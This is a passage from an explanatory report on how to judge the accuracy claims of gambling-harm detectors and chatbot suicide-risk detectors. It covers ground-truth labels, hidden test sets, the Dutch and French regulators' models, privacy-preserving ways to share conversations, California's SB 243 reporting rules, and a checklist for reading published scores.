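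Ghaharian and colleagues would accept self-exclusion, questionnaires and perhaps single warning signs such as chasing losses as ground truth, as long as each dataset's documentation lets others reproduce the labels. Expert ratings based on undisclosed reasoning would not qualify. Accepting several kinds of label is sensible because any single one can mislead badly, but detectors may then rank differently on different labels. A buyer should treat such a disagreement as a finding about the detectors rather than average it away. Labels based on chasing losses would also be circular for any detector that uses the same bets.

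The documentation would state which period the betting records cover and when the researchers obtained the label. Those dates would show that Carla's questionnaire covered her losses in January while the matched records covered only the autumn.

The organisers could keep the test labels hidden so that developers can't tune a detector to them. A company could run its detector on the test data and submit only the predictions. This would protect its software, but the organisers couldn't tell how the company produced the predictions. The company could instead submit a sealed program for the organisers to run on hidden data, but this takes more work.

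Hidden labels don't help much if companies can submit as often as they like. Suppose a company enters 20 versions of its detector in a test with 64 cases. If each version has a true sensitivity of 80% and makes errors independently of the others, the best would score about 89% by luck. The organisers could limit the number of entries or publish every result.

The proposal also lists accuracy claims from three companies. Sustainable Interaction advertised above 80%, Mindway AI 87% and Entain over 90%. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that we can't compare these numbers without knowing how each company defined risk, what the base rate was and how each company tested its detector on new data. Nobody has independently reviewed the claims, and companies may not have published worse results.

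The product with the highest accuracy isn't necessarily the best, since a detector that flags nobody is 90% accurate if 10% of customers are problem gamblers. Accuracy also depends on the label it is measured against. If the 87% figure for Mindway AI's product measures agreement with experts like those whose ratings trained it, it may be weak evidence of agreement with the PGSI.

### Who could hold the gambling data

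Operators have the most detailed records, but they choose what outsiders see. A regulator can order every licensed operator to hand over data in the same format, but only in its own country. A university or independent trust could combine data from several countries, but companies might refuse to contribute. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest that legal mandates are the most likely way to keep a benchmark up to date. Massachusetts already requires casinos to supply anonymized customer data to its gaming commission, which must make the data available to qualified researchers.

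Dutch law both creates a dataset and restricts its use. Operators must store betting records in a digital vault that the regulator can read, in principle only for supervision. The Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Markers of Risk* describes an early project that used these records to compare operators instead of scoring individual players. Because of legal limits, the regulator couldn't show its data to its consultants, so they discussed methods using simulated data. The regulator also had no independent measure of which players were at risk, and it didn't want to use self-exclusion as one.

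A separate provision lets independent researchers request data from the casinos. Charles de Leau, a doctoral student, was the first to use it, according to the University of Amsterdam. He and two professors built a model using every bet placed at 13 online casinos from July 2023 to July 2025. The Dutch regulator published the model on its website in August 2026 as free, open-source software. De Leau's funding came from the regulator's addiction prevention fund.

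The university's announcement doesn't say which label the model was trained to predict or give any error rates. Collecting every bet solves the problem of unrepresentative volunteers, but it doesn't reveal which players were in trouble. The regulator plans to compare the model's risk scores with those of the operators. Somebody will still have to find out which score is right when they disagree, and even scores that agree could both miss a player in trouble, such as Ben.

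Focus Gaming News' *French regulator flags “concerning” findings from new European-first gambling risk algorithm* reports that the French regulator, the ANJ, validated its algorithm against the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, the questionnaire that contains the PGSI. The algorithm sorts players into four groups using 23 indicators of spending, frequency, use of protection tools and player history. The report doesn't say whether the questionnaire also supplied the training labels, or what the algorithm's sensitivity and precision were.

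The ANJ has nonetheless used the results to judge operators. The algorithm identified about 600,000 likely excessive gamblers in the second half of 2025, or 8.7% of online players, while operators identified only 89,000 in the whole year. The ANJ considers the operators' efforts inadequate. They may well be, but the gap can't be measured without knowing the algorithm's precision. If half of the 600,000 flags were false alarms, the operators' list would be considerably more complete than it appears.

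The ANJ also reports that high-risk players account for 60% of operators' revenue. The algorithm uses spending as an indicator, so it was bound to select people who spend a lot. The figure is therefore weak evidence that harm produces the revenue. The University of Amsterdam repeats the figure as if it were for online casinos, although these are illegal in France.

A public algorithm at least lets outsiders run the same calculation and look for errors. Spain's proposal goes further and would require every operator to use the same model, so its mistakes would affect them all.

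### Sharing chatbot conversations

A list of bets is sensitive even without names, but a conversation without names can still identify its writer. Dana's messages mention a print shop, a layoff in March and an old dog, which a former colleague might recognize. Removing those details would protect her, but the case would lose the detail about the dog that makes it difficult.

Social media researchers can sometimes share a benchmark without distributing the text of the posts. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), psychiatrists rated the severity of suicidal Reddit posts. Approved researchers can obtain the post identifiers, ratings and instructions, but not the text, which they retrieve from Reddit using the code provided. If users delete their posts, later researchers will have a smaller test set and may not be able to reproduce earlier scores. This method doesn't work for chatbots, because there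 is no public copy of the conversations to retrieve.

Synthetic data are another option. Zendle and Newall released artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in their data on 424 British gamblers. Such records are useful for testing software, but they aren't reliable evidence about kinds of gambler missing from the 424. A language model that rewrites real conversations could also remove the oddities that make people hard to detect, such as the Ash user's code of shapes and colours. A company could check for this by running several detectors on the real and synthetic conversations. If the detectors rank differently on the two sets, the synthetic set isn't a safe substitute.

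Outside evaluators could also test a detector without receiving private conversations. They could build a hidden test set from donated chats, and the company could let them run its detector on it. This would allow a fair comparison between companies, but only on the text of the chats. A detector that also uses summaries of earlier conversations or a prediction of the user's age would lack part of its normal input.

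To measure performance among real users, evaluators would need to work inside the company's own systems. They could draw the random sample themselves, have clinicians label it there, and take away only the counts. The company would keep the conversations, but it shouldn't be able to choose the sample or block an unfavourable result. Users would still have to consent, and those who do may differ from those who refuse.

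Reporting laws could produce some public figures, though they may not be useful. California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a detector works. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals even if one reached 9,000 of its 12,000 users in danger and the other reached only 1,000 of 50,000. A company could also double its count by lowering its threshold, or reduce it by pausing repeat banners, as Claude does. A more informative report would add the results of a random audit, including how many unflagged conversations clinicians read and how many cases they found.

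### A checklist for reading a published score

Readers can apply this list to a gambling product or a chatbot detector. If a report leaves out the label, the base rate or the error counts, they can't compare its headline figure with any other detector's.

| Look for | Be cautious if |
|---|---|
| The exact state or statement the detector should find | The test used suicidal statements but the company claims to measure suicide risk |
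| What the score counts: messages, conversations or people, and over what period | The report compares a share of messages with a share of weekly users |
| Who or what supplied the labels | The labels came from self-exclusion, a keyword list or a model similar to the detector |
| The dates of the records, the labels and any intervention | The detector could see behaviour from after the label, or staff had already stepped in |
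| How the researchers chose the non-cases | They left out borderline people, or included many inactive accounts |
| The base rate in the test and among real users | Half of the test items are cases and the report gives only precision |
| True and false flags, and true and false non-flags, at the threshold in use | The report gives only accuracy or AUC |
| The number of cases and a confidence interval | A sensitivity rests on a few dozen cases |
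| A random check of people the detector didn't flag | Reviewers looked only at flagged people |
| Results from a later date and another platform | The developer tested only on data like the training data |
| Results by age, sex and language | The report gives one overall figure, or some groups contain very few cases |
| Who ran the test, how many versions they tried and who could block publication | The vendor tested its own product on private data and published one number |
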